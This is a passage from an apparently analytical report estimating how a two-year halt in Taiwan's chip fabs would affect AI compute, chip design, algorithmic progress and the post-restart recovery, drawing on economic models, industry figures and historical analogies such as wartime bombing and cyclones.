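| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Anthropic's experience doesn't show which of the first two columns is more accurate. A two- to threefold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times the labour if ρ is zero and about 4.5 to 12 times if ρ is −0.2, and no one has measured the labour precisely enough to distinguish these ranges. The columns differ clearly only at levels of AI labour that no lab has reached.

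The last column matches an estimate for American manufacturing, which Epoch AI has used to argue that improvement through software alone would soon stall. Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, giving ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. Forethought doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply labour many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. When eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every colleague were as good as the best, their median answer was six times.

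Forethought also argues that estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. A lab that expected years without new chips would have good reason to do the same, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments early or learning more from small ones. Forethought further argues that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, as long as the lab doesn't need to run more ambitious ones.

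Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and zero. This range is an informed opinion, based largely on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could achieve. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year on existing hardware. It thinks bottlenecks in this range would make little difference at first, but the table already shows a threefold gap between ρ at zero and ρ at −0.2 when labour has grown a thousandfold.

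### Conflicting estimates from the labs' own choices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes.

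Whitfill and Wu express the result as σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily.

In a second model, researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive even as each operation became cheaper, because the training runs grew so much. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

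If labour can replace compute, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone needs λ to be larger than β in the research equation introduced earlier, meaning that the gains from extra research effort must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The estimated ratio λ/β at OpenAI, about 0.95, would fall just short of the required 1. If labour cannot replace compute, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

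Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They also report several checks and call the results similar, but in one check, calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

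Forethought objects to the second model because the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But labs may have made up for the lost experiments by hiring many more people.

In the second model, an outage would hurt research less than the model's σ suggests. If training runs stopped growing, experiments would not have to grow either, so a lab could keep running as many as before. Progress would slow only as ideas became harder to find. Compute for experiments would become scarce after the outage, when new chips allowed larger training runs and researchers again needed larger experiments to prepare for them.

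### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the whole formula by asking when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. An outage would come close to halting that growth.

They answer this by multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so they set the return at 1: in the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capabilities, which they set at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The third is the increase in research productivity from each additional point. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each point must raise research productivity by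 more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that each point has added about 9% to research effort since coding agents appeared. When algorithms double in efficiency, ideas become harder to find, and labs need about twice the research effort to keep up the pace. AI that adds 15% per point would supply all of that increase, but at 9% it would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold.

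The gap is smaller if algorithms have been improving sixfold a year, as the newer estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests, because the threshold then falls to about 9%. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it falls to 7%, and the observed figure would already be above it. But research effort has probably grown more than threefold a year since labs began running so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the benefit per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

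Their numbers can be added to the earlier calculation of a freeze in experimental compute. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, algorithms start out improving threefold a year, and human staff and all compute stay fixed. If r is 6.5 times the productivity gain per ECI point, then

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)gt]^(1/(1−r))

where g is again the natural logarithm of 3.

| Productivity gain per ECI point | Algorithmic efficiency after 1 year | After 2 years |
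|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1× | 3.2× |
| 9% | 2.5× | 4.8× |
| 15.4% (the threshold) | 3× | 9× |
| 20% | 3.8× | 36× |

At 9%, AI-run research makes up for about two-fifths of the progress lost in a two-year freeze, measured in logarithms. At the threshold, it makes up for all of the lost progress, and at 20%, algorithms improve faster during the outage than they did before. These results assume the gain per point stays constant. If labour and compute are complements, the gain would shrink as more AI researchers shared the same chips, so a lab could start above the threshold and later drop below it.

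### Fast progress during the outage or after it

If AI labour can replace compute, the fastest progress might come before any factory reopened. Suppose a lab went through the whole explosion Forethought describes and gained five orders of magnitude in effective compute on its old chips. New chips that raised training compute tenfold would then add one more. They would also let the lab run ten times as many copies of an already very capable AI. The outage would have removed only the growth that came from hardware, and new chips would restore it.

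If AI labour cannot replace compute, the chip shortage would limit progress. AI researchers could still write code, plan experiments and choose the most promising ones, but they would have too little compute to test most of their ideas. A recovery in chip supply would then have an unusually large effect on research. In the formula, when ρ is negative and labour is abundant, the pace of progress is proportional to experimental compute, so doubling that compute would double the pace. If ρ were zero and the weights equal, the same doubling would raise the pace by only about 40%.

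A mixture of the two seems most likely. The evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI labour already speeds up research severalfold, which would soften the slowdown in the first year or two. But we can infer little from it about the far larger amounts of AI labour at which a ceiling would appear. The outage's timing therefore matters a great deal. An outage in 2024 would have stopped the growth of compute when AI could contribute little to research. By 2027 or later, the labs might be close to the threshold, or past it, with far more chips already running when the outage began.

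## Would chip designs keep advancing without a factory to make them?

Chip designs would keep advancing during an outage, because most of the work needs only engineers, software and ordinary computers. But engineers find a chip's last faults by testing samples from a working fab, so the new designs would pile up untested, and most would need at least one correction. A company could come out of a two-year outage with a generation or two of finished designs and still need a year or more to ship the newest one in volume.

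### From architecture to volume production

Engineers first choose a chip's architecture, including how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory, and how it will communicate with other chips. They then describe the circuit in a specialised programming language. The description sets out what the chip does at each tick of its clock, but not where any transistor goes. In the next stage, verification, they simulate the description and try to prove parts of it correct. They can also load it onto reprogrammable chips, which run it much faster than a simulation does.

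Physical layout turns the description into a map of transistors and wires. The map must follow the foundry's design rules, such as the minimum distance between wires. After tape-out, the foundry makes the masks that carry the pattern and runs a small batch of wafers. Engineers test these first chips with real software and at different voltages and temperatures, fix any problems they find, and order volume production.

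| Step | What it needs | During an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and circuit description | Engineers and computers | Continues |
| Simulation and verification | Engineers, many computers, reprogrammable chips | Continues on existing machines |
| Physical layout | The same, plus the foundry's design rules | Continues for processes whose rules are already settled |
| Test silicon | A working fab | Stops, except at fabs outside Taiwan |
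| Corrections | Engineers, plus results from test silicon | Continues only for faults that simulation can reveal |
| Volume production | Fabs, memory and packaging | Stops |

IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains that designers also depend on specialised software and licensed circuit blocks. The main suppliers of both are American and European, but some of the designers are in Taiwan. According to NAND Research, the Taiwanese company MediaTek designs one of Google's two newest TPUs and the American company Broadcom designs the other. A war could halt some design work as well as the fabs. Nvidia would also lose most of its income when it ran out of chips to sell, though it could probably pay its engineers for years.

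The lack of test silicon would matter most. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran late. The survey covers many kinds of chip and relies on companies' own reports, so the rates for Nvidia or Google may be quite different.

### Moving a design to another foundry

A designer who lost access to TSMC could keep the architecture and most of the circuit description, but would have to redo nearly all the later design work. Samsung and Intel have their own transistors, design rules and libraries of ready-made circuits. Signal timing also differs between foundries, so a layout that works at TSMC may fail elsewhere even if another foundry could print it.

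Tesla has adapted its AI5 chip design for both TSMC and Samsung, which will each make a version. Elon Musk wrote that the two versions differ physically because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*. The Samsung version reached tape-out several months after the TSMC one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*.

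Several months is close to a best case, because Tesla had chosen both foundries before either version was finished and AI5 is a fairly simple chip. It has one die, about half the maximum size, and what looks like ordinary memory. Nvidia's Rubin joins two large dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. For a chip like that, a designer who started only when the outage began would more likely need the years that Stratechery expects.

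Preparing a chip design for two foundries in advance is expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry Hopes to Gain Clients As Chip Designers Ease Geopolitical Risks* cites an older estimate of about $540 million to implement an advanced design on a 5-nanometre process, and few companies would want to pay that twice. Nvidia could easily afford it, but the two versions would differ in speed, power use and yield. Still, Liu and Wang report in *Apple, Qualcomm rethink heavy reliance on TSMC as costs rise* that Qualcomm plans to return to using two foundries. Apple is also looking for a second supplier, but Counterpoint Research expects Intel's limited capacity to keep Apple from moving much of its production there.

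### Better designs and smaller transistors

Nvidia's own accounts suggest that AI chips have improved mostly through better design rather than smaller transistors, so designers might still make progress while the fabs stood still. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, has broken down the sources of the increase in how fast a single Nvidia chip can run AI models. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) reports his breakdown for the ten years up to the H100, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends it to the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip.

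| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2× | 2× |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

By this count, better manufacturing contributed a factor of three in 12 years, or about 10% a year. That probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because smaller transistors also made room for new circuits. Even in a fixed 16-bit format, performance has risen 36% a year. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes this to growing transistor counts and other manufacturing improvements, as well as specialised design.

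The two largest design gains will also be hard to repeat. AI chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. The other gain came from instructions that each do more arithmetic, which saves energy because a chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and its data, whatever the instruction does. That overhead was 20 times the energy of the arithmetic for a single multiply-and-add, but Dally puts it at 16% for a modern instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers, so removing it would save little. He still expects about another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gives no date.

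Designers have other ways to improve chips besides shrinking transistors. Nvidia's GB300 gives about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200 in Epoch AI's data, although TSMC makes both on the same process. Rubin has about 62% more transistors than the GB300, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Yet Nvidia rates it at 3.5 times Blackwell's speed for training and five times for running models, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports. Rubin's memory moves 22 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the B200.

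Google's eighth-generation TPUs owe much of their improvement to memory and networking. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the training chip, TPU 8t, gives nearly three times as much computing power per pod (a group of up to 9,600 linked chips) as the previous generation. A new 4-bit format doubles the speed of the chip's matrix units, according to Tom's Hardware, so other changes may account for only about a 1.5-fold gain in arithmetic. The TPU 8i, for running models, has three times as much on-chip memory and twice the bandwidth between chips. Google says it does 80% more work per dollar.

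Such gains barely show in counts of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year when memory and communication between chips were also taken into account, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of this kind of progress could continue in chip designs during an outage. High-bandwidth memory is made mostly in Korea, so manufacturers could also keep producing better versions of it.

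### The yearly rate of improvement

The best available estimate is that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this from the prices, specifications and sales of 24 chips up to the end of 2025. It measured performance as a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doubling the speed by halving the precision doesn't count as an improvement.

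Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. So an outage of a given length could delay a large improvement or very little, depending on when it began.

Performance per chip has grown somewhat faster, at about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. After an outage, however, wafer output may be the limit, and some of the gain per chip came from using more silicon. The B200 has two dies of the largest possible size, while the H100 has one. Without the extra silicon and the 4-bit format, the B200's gain over the H100 is only 1.2-fold, according to Dally's breakdown.

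A reasonable estimate for an outage is therefore 1.5-fold a year if design progress continues at its recent pace. A cautious alternative is 1.36-fold, which matches both the bottom of Epoch AI's range and Rahman's fixed-format trend. Over two years, these rates compound to 2.2-fold and 1.8-fold. Both rates include some manufacturing progress, which would be harder to keep up.

### Process research outside Taiwan

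Researchers develop a new manufacturing process by running wafers, measuring the results and adjusting the recipe. TSMC does most of this in Taiwan, so that work would stop when the fabs did. This would also affect chip designers, because a foundry keeps revising its design rules until a process is ready. They could finish layouts for TSMC's existing processes, but a layout for the next one would be based on provisional rules.

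Samsung and Intel could continue their own research. Samsung is preparing to make Tesla's chip on a 2-nanometre process in Taylor, Texas. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* reports that Intel is concentrating on its most advanced processes, 18A and 14A, as it expands in the United States. But both companies would have far more orders than they could fill, so they would have to choose between running test wafers for research and making wafers for customers.

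TSMC's plans for Arizona also include a research centre, according to Electronics360's *AMD may use TSMC, not Samsung, for future chips* (2025). The centre could preserve some of the company's knowledge if it was running before the outage. Even so, TSMC would probably restart with much the same processes it had when it stopped.

### How far AI could speed up design

Companies that sell chip-design software report large gains from AI. Synopsys claims that one AI workflow produces a checked circuit description up to 50 times as fast, and Cadence says that one checking loop went from five weeks to less than a day. Wang cautions that these figures cover selected tasks. If writing the circuit description takes a fifth of a project, doing it 20 times as fast shortens the project by only 19%.

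To estimate the effect on a whole project, Wang divides it into stages and calculates the new duration as a fraction of the old:

R = h + Σ (wᵢ / sᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a stage's share of the original time, sᵢ is the stage's speedup, and h is the extra time spent managing and checking the AI's work. In the central scenario, for roughly 2027 to 2031, writing the design becomes 4 times as fast, verification 2 times, physical layout and its checks 1.25 times, manufacturing 1.03 times, and testing finished chips 1.2 times. The whole project becomes 1.47 times as fast. Wang stresses that all the inputs are assumptions.

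An outage would leave only the stages before tape-out running, and AI helps most with those. Splitting Wang's scenarios at that point, and counting all the extra checking time before it, gives these results:

| Scenario | Before tape-out | After tape-out | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.2× | 1.02× | 1.16× |
| Central | 1.7× | 1.08× | 1.47× |
| Stretch | 2.8× | 1.2× | 2.0× |

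AI could therefore help designers do more during the outage than they normally would in that time, and much stronger AI might exceed even the stretch scenario. However, it would do little to shorten the wait for finished chips after the outage. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have made the calculations behind some masks 40 to 60 times faster, but a wafer still has to go through every manufacturing step in the fab.

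Wang also warns that an AI system can misread a requirement and then write tests that contain the same mistake, so the design passes and the fault stays hidden. Normally, the first chips made from the design would expose some of these faults within months. During an outage, engineers might base a second generation of chips on the faulty design. But a long outage would also give companies far more time than usual to check their designs, and each fault they caught could save months after the restart.

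### What would be ready at the restart

The fabs would probably restart with the chips they were making when they stopped. The masks for those chips exist, the designs work, and engineers restoring normal yields would not want to debug a new design at the same time.

A newer chip could follow quickly if its maker had tested it before the outage. Wccftech reported that when Nvidia presented its Rubin platform in January 2026, it already had all six of the platform's chips back from the fab and in its laboratories. Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Rubin when Epoch AI reviewed chip sales at the end of October. An outage that began between those dates would have held back a nearly finished product.

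Designs completed during the outage would take longer to reach production. Test chips would take about four months to make and perhaps three to examine, and the first production chips would take another four to seven months. The total would be roughly a year if the design works the first time, and closer to a year and a half if it needs a complete second attempt. Engineers can fix some faults by changing only the upper layers of wiring, often on part-finished wafers.

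Companies could shorten the wait by testing abroad. A test run takes only a few wafers, so TSMC's Arizona fabs could make samples of chips designed for the processes they offer, even if no fab outside Taiwan could make them in volume. Samples made by Samsung or Intel would reveal errors in the circuit description, but not errors in a layout meant for TSMC.

After a two-year outage, a company with two finished generations of chip designs would have good reason to skip the older one, since each wafer would yield more computing power with the newer design. The newer chip might also suit AI models better, because designers waiting for a fab could keep revising their plans as algorithms changed. Google had to guess several years ahead what its latest TPUs would be used for. But skipping a generation would mean introducing two years of new circuits, memory and chip-to-chip links at once, without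 any experience of the chip in between. The 1.8- to 2.2-fold improvement would therefore probably reach data centres a year or more after the fabs reopened.

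## Would compute return to its old trend or stay behind?

After an outage, compute would probably recover only part of the lost growth and so stay behind its old trend. The production rate rises because engineers design better chips and companies build more capacity to make them. Design work can continue during an outage, so that part of the growth would return soon after the factories reopened. The growth from added capacity would be lost unless companies had kept building elsewhere.

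### Catching up or resuming

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when AI labs pause and later restart. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the labs catch up with it after the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a two-year pause permanently delays progress by two years. AI Impacts expects something in between. Both models apply equally well to the supply of chips.

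Economists ask the same question about wars, natural disasters and financial crises. They call a shock temporary if output returns to the path it would have followed without the shock, and permanent if a gap remains after growth resumes. In this sense, even a two-year outage could do permanent damage.

### What two lost years would do to the compute stock

No published model covers this case, but simple arithmetic shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose the compute stock is 1 when a total outage begins, no chips wear out, and both the stock and the production rate would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. After two years the stock is still 1, while on the old trend it would have reached 2.5², or 6.25.

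Let p be the production rate at the restart divided by the rate just before the outage. If production then grows 2.5-fold a year, the stock s years after the restart is

S = 1 + p × (2.5^s − 1)

If production capacity is on its old trend when the factories reopen, p is 6.25. If capacity restarts exactly where it stopped, p is 1. If the factories make the same number of chips as before but with designs 2.2 times as powerful, which is the more optimistic estimate of two years of design progress, p is 2.2.

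| Years after the restart | Old trend | Capacity on trend (p = 6.25) | Same number of better chips (p = 2.2) | Capacity as before (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 39 | 33.8 | 12.6 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 98 | 92 | 33 | 15.6 |

With capacity on trend, the stock of compute grows tenfold in the first year. It never quite reaches the old path, because the 5.25 units of compute that weren't produced during the outage are still missing. But this shortfall falls from 84% of the trend stock on the day of the restart to 13% after two years and 5% after three.

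If the factories reopen with the same capacity as before, the stock stays at 16% of its trend level, or two years behind. The same chips are missing in both cases, and almost all of the difference comes from how much computing power the factories can produce when they reopen.

Wear makes little difference. At the 30% a year that *GATE* assumes, the stock would shrink to 0.55 during the outage. If production capacity were on trend at the restart, the stock would still reach about 11.4 after one year and 35.9 after two. This is slightly closer to the trend than in the table, because some of the missing chips would have worn out by then anyway.

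The trend's growth rate matters more. If compute had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the missing chips would still make up a quarter of the trend stock two years after the restart. The stock's growth would probably have slowed somewhat even without an outage. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, and a stock cannot keep growing faster than the production that feeds it.

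The industry could make up for a slow start by growing faster afterwards. If production restarted at its old level and then grew threefold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it would need ten years to regain its trend. At fourfold a year it would need about four years, and at sixfold, the rate that Epoch AI reports for 2023, about two. But the 2023 surge would be much harder to repeat because it began when AI used far fewer chips than it does now.

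Better designs shorten the delay without any new factories. With the same number of chips, a 1.8- to 2.2-fold improvement would leave compute about 1.1 to 1.4 years behind its trend instead of two. The delay would be nearly two years at first and would shrink as the new designs reached production. According to *GATE*, hardware improvements help only newly made chips, whereas better software helps existing chips too. This limit on hardware improvements would hardly slow the recovery, because new chips would provide more total computing power than old ones within a year.

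To return fully to the trend, the world would also have to make about three times as many AI chips at the restart as before the outage.

### Bombed cities and cyclones

Research on wars and disasters offers some evidence on whether lost capacity comes back. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test whether a huge but temporary shock moves economic activity for good. They studied 303 Japanese cities and measured each one's share of the national population. In their model, a city's share has a normal level and a deviation from it, and the deviation carries over from one period to the next:

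deviation next period = ρ × deviation now + new shocks

A ρ of 1 means that a bombed city never regains its relative size, while a ρ of 0 means that the effect of the bombing has vanished by the next period. Davis and Weinstein estimated ρ by comparing each city's growth from 1947 to 1960 with its growth from 1940 to 1947, using deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of the bombs. The estimate was close to zero, so the typical city had regained its relative size within 15 years of the war. When they allowed for prewar growth, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965.

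Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its prewar growth trend. Government reconstruction money had little to do with this. In the four most heavily destroyed cities, which grew by 55% to 96%, it explained less than one percentage point of the growth.

The study bears on whether Taiwan would recover its place among chipmakers, but it is little guide to how many chips the world would have, since a city can regain its share of a country that has become poorer. Davis and Weinstein also explain the recovery largely by advantages that bombs cannot destroy, such as harbours, rivers and plains, whereas Taiwan's advantages are its engineers and suppliers. In the bombed cities with casualties, deaths averaged about 1% of the population, so most people could come back and rebuild. The closest parallel is a Taiwan that has lost its fabs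 but kept its engineers. Studies of the long-term effects of bombing have had mixed results, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*.

Another study compares economies with their own earlier growth, which is closer to the question about compute. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined weather records of some 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008 with national income figures. They tested four predictions that other economists had made about the aftermath of a disaster:

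- "Creative destruction": rebuilding and new ideas make the economy grow faster.
- "Build back better": output falls at first, but modern replacements eventually raise it above the old trend.
- "Recovery to trend": growth slows, then speeds up until the loss has gone.
- "No recovery": growth resumes, but income stays below its old path.

The data supported the last one. Growth was slightly slower for about 15 years after a cyclone, and no rebound followed within 20 years. A storm stronger than 90% of those in the data left income per person 7.4% lower two decades later, which undid 3.7 years of average development. Rich and poor countries both showed this pattern. One possible reason is that people rebuild their homes with money they would otherwise have put into productive investment.

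Losses of this size would matter little for AI. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a permanent loss of 7.4% is a delay of about a month. The more relevant finding is that scarcity after cyclones did not attract enough investment to bring output back to trend, although in theory it should, because each remaining factory or machine earns more. The incentive to invest would be much stronger for AI chips, because the whole world would be short of them and some of its richest companies would be bidding for the first deliveries.

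### Other technologies that stopped and restarted

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technical progress, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies. It looked for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a burst of growth that returned to the trend because an important input had improved during the pause. It found no good example, though there should be some if interrupted technologies usually returned to their old trends.

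The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend, but did not quite get there. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and no major advance came until 1963. Jet engines were being developed for aircraft during that time, and once private buyers could get them, cars broke the record repeatedly for two years before progress paused again.

Optical fibres returned fully to trend after a pause, but the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once and most earlier generations had needed only one. For Prohibition in the United States, there are no good figures for the cost of making drinks before and after the ban. Industry in general improved while alcohol was illegal, so the cost could have fallen suddenly when the ban ended, but Americans drank less after it than before, which does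 not suggest such a fall.

Warships are a harder case. A reader commenting online on the survey pointed to the treaties that limited naval construction between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving while the treaties were in force, and after they lapsed the United States built aircraft carriers rapidly. By the reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight, the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during World War II.

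The survey's author found figures for total tonnage that seemed to show a catch-up in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other great power's. A specialist in naval history then persuaded the author that the figures were unreliable, in places off by a factor of ten. The author also concluded that fleet size depends mostly on how much a country chooses to spend, whatever the state of the technology. Another participant argued that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without the treaties.

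According to the survey, catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. This is weaker evidence about an outage than about a ban. The survey's suggested explanations are that governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and talented people leave a restricted field, and suppliers lose an important customer. The first does not apply to an outage, and the last hardly does, since customers would want more chips than anyone could make. One reader also objected in the comments on AI Impacts' blog that AI may differ from most technologies because its main bottleneck is compute, but an outage would interrupt the supply of compute itself.

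For both the land speed record and the carriers, designers had a much better component ready when construction resumed. Carrier production rose far more because a government at war paid for it on a huge scale and had shipyards that could do the work.

### What would push compute towards its old trend

For compute to recover fully after two years, chipmakers would need to make about three times as many AI chips in the first months of resumed production as in the last months before the outage. The supply of processor dies might not be the main obstacle, because TSMC could triple its output of AI dies by diverting wafers from phone and computer chips.

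Packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be harder to triple, because AI already uses nearly all the capacity for both. Memory makers could keep expanding during an outage, and companies could build packaging plants in Korea or the United States. But a plant that packages AI chips would sit idle while nobody made the dies, so its owner would need to be very confident that production would restart, or have a government willing to cover the losses.

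New fabs outside Taiwan would help less in a two-year outage than in a longer one, because a fab started on the first day would barely have opened by the end. Fabs already under construction abroad would contribute sooner. After four or five years without Taiwan, new foreign fabs could make a large difference. If Taiwan's own fabs then reopened undamaged, the world might have more capacity than it would have had without the crisis, and compute could eventually rise above its old trend.

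Money would probably be available at the restart. Labs would have unspent funds, installed chips would be earning more than usual, and governments that had just experienced the shortage might subsidise production.

If the stock of compute grew tenfold in a year, data centres and power supplies would also have to be ready for several times as much hardware, even allowing for more efficient chips. Companies would have had to keep building them for two years with no chips to install. Some would, especially where a power connection takes years to obtain, but few would build empty data centres across whole regions.

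### What would keep it behind

The most lasting loss would be the people who know how to run TSMC's process. Suppliers could replace the machines once they had caught up with their orders. But according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a few people reportedly hold part of the knowledge that gives TSMC its edge. If they died or scattered, other engineers would have to rediscover what they knew, and money could speed that up only to a limited extent.

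Even if a blockade harmed nobody, Taiwan's engineers would miss out on most of two years' experience making wafers. Some staff would leave for fabs abroad and not return. Their new employers would gain, which would reduce the global loss, but the teams that ran Taiwan's most advanced lines would be weaker.

A recession would make the recovery harder to finance. Goldman Sachs estimated that the chip shortage of the early 2020s, when the shortfall was about 20%, affected 169 industries and took 0.5 to 1% off economic growth. Losing Taiwan's chip output would be far worse. Earlier research cited by Hsiang and Jina found that a banking crisis left income 7.5% lower ten years later, which is a rough guide to the effect of a deep slump.

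Such a fall in income would not by itself prevent companies from buying chips, since AI is still a small part of the economy. The greater danger is that investors would withdraw. AI companies and chipmakers spend heavily in advance because they expect rapid growth to continue, and an outage would interrupt that growth for years. TSMC would have lost most of its sales just when it needed to pay for repairs and expansion. Investors might return quickly once chips were available again, but AI Impacts expects talented people to return to a stalled field more slowly than investors would.

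The balance between these forces depends mainly on the cause of the outage. After a two-year blockade that left the fabs and their staff intact, the improved designs would be available, and the number of AI chips might rise fairly soon to between one and two times its old level. If both happened, compute would settle roughly five to sixteen months behind its old trend. This estimate rests on a judgement about how fast packaging, memory and data centres could expand, and a strong government programme could shorten the lag.

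After a war, compute could fall behind by more than the length of the outage. If no chips were made for two years and production then restarted at half its old level, measured in computing power, growth at the old rate would leave the stock of compute about 2.8 years behind its old trend. A recovery that depended on new fabs and inexperienced staff might not reach the old growth rate for some time, and the gap would widen until it did.

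### Why algorithms would stay behind too

In the research model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a lasting loss of compute also means a lasting loss of algorithmic progress. The paper does not apply the model to an outage, but a simple version shows how this works. Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that experimental compute, E, is a fixed share of the compute stock. The equation then becomes

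dA/dt = k × E

where k is the natural logarithm of 2.5, and A and E both start at 1. Algorithmic efficiency grows with the running total of all the experimental compute that researchers have used. On the old trend, A rises 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the usual estimate of threefold. During a two-year outage E stays at 1, so A reaches only 2.8 instead of 6.25.

| Years after the restart | A on the old trend | A if capacity is on trend | A if capacity restarts where it stopped |
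|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 15.6 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 39 | 26 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 98 | 80 | 17.5 |

If compute returns to its old trend, algorithms do too, but later. A year after the restart, the stock of compute is at two-thirds of its trend level, while algorithms are at less than half of theirs, because researchers need time to turn the new chips into discoveries. After three years, algorithms have closed most of the gap.

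If compute stays two years behind its old trend, algorithms fall further behind theirs after the factories reopen. At the restart they are only about ten months behind, because researchers kept making progress on their old chips. Three years later they are almost two years behind, because each new discovery takes more experimental compute than the last and labs always have less than they would have had on the old trend. The progress made during the outage remains, but it becomes a smaller share of the total.

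In the long run, algorithmic efficiency (A) is proportional to E raised to the power λ/β. With the paper's λ/β of 0.95 for OpenAI, a stock permanently at 16% of its trend would leave algorithmic efficiency about 5.7 times lower than it would otherwise have been.

More researchers could reduce that loss considerably. In the version of the model where human labour makes up two-thirds of the research input, the permanent shortfall would be only about 1.8-fold if staff numbers stayed on their own trend. The model does not include AI systems that do research themselves. If such systems could replace most experiments, algorithms could return to their old trend, or pass it, while compute was still behind.

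## How large would the jump in effective compute be?

In the first year after a two-year outage, effective compute might grow from 7.5-fold, its normal yearly rate, to about 31-fold. The lower part of that range looks more likely after a blockade that left Taiwan's factories intact. The jump could exceed 100-fold if better algorithms worked only in larger training runs, but then AI would hardly have improved during the outage. These figures come from a simple illustration that combines the growth rates and recovery paths discussed so far, not from a published model.

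### Which gains wait for the restart

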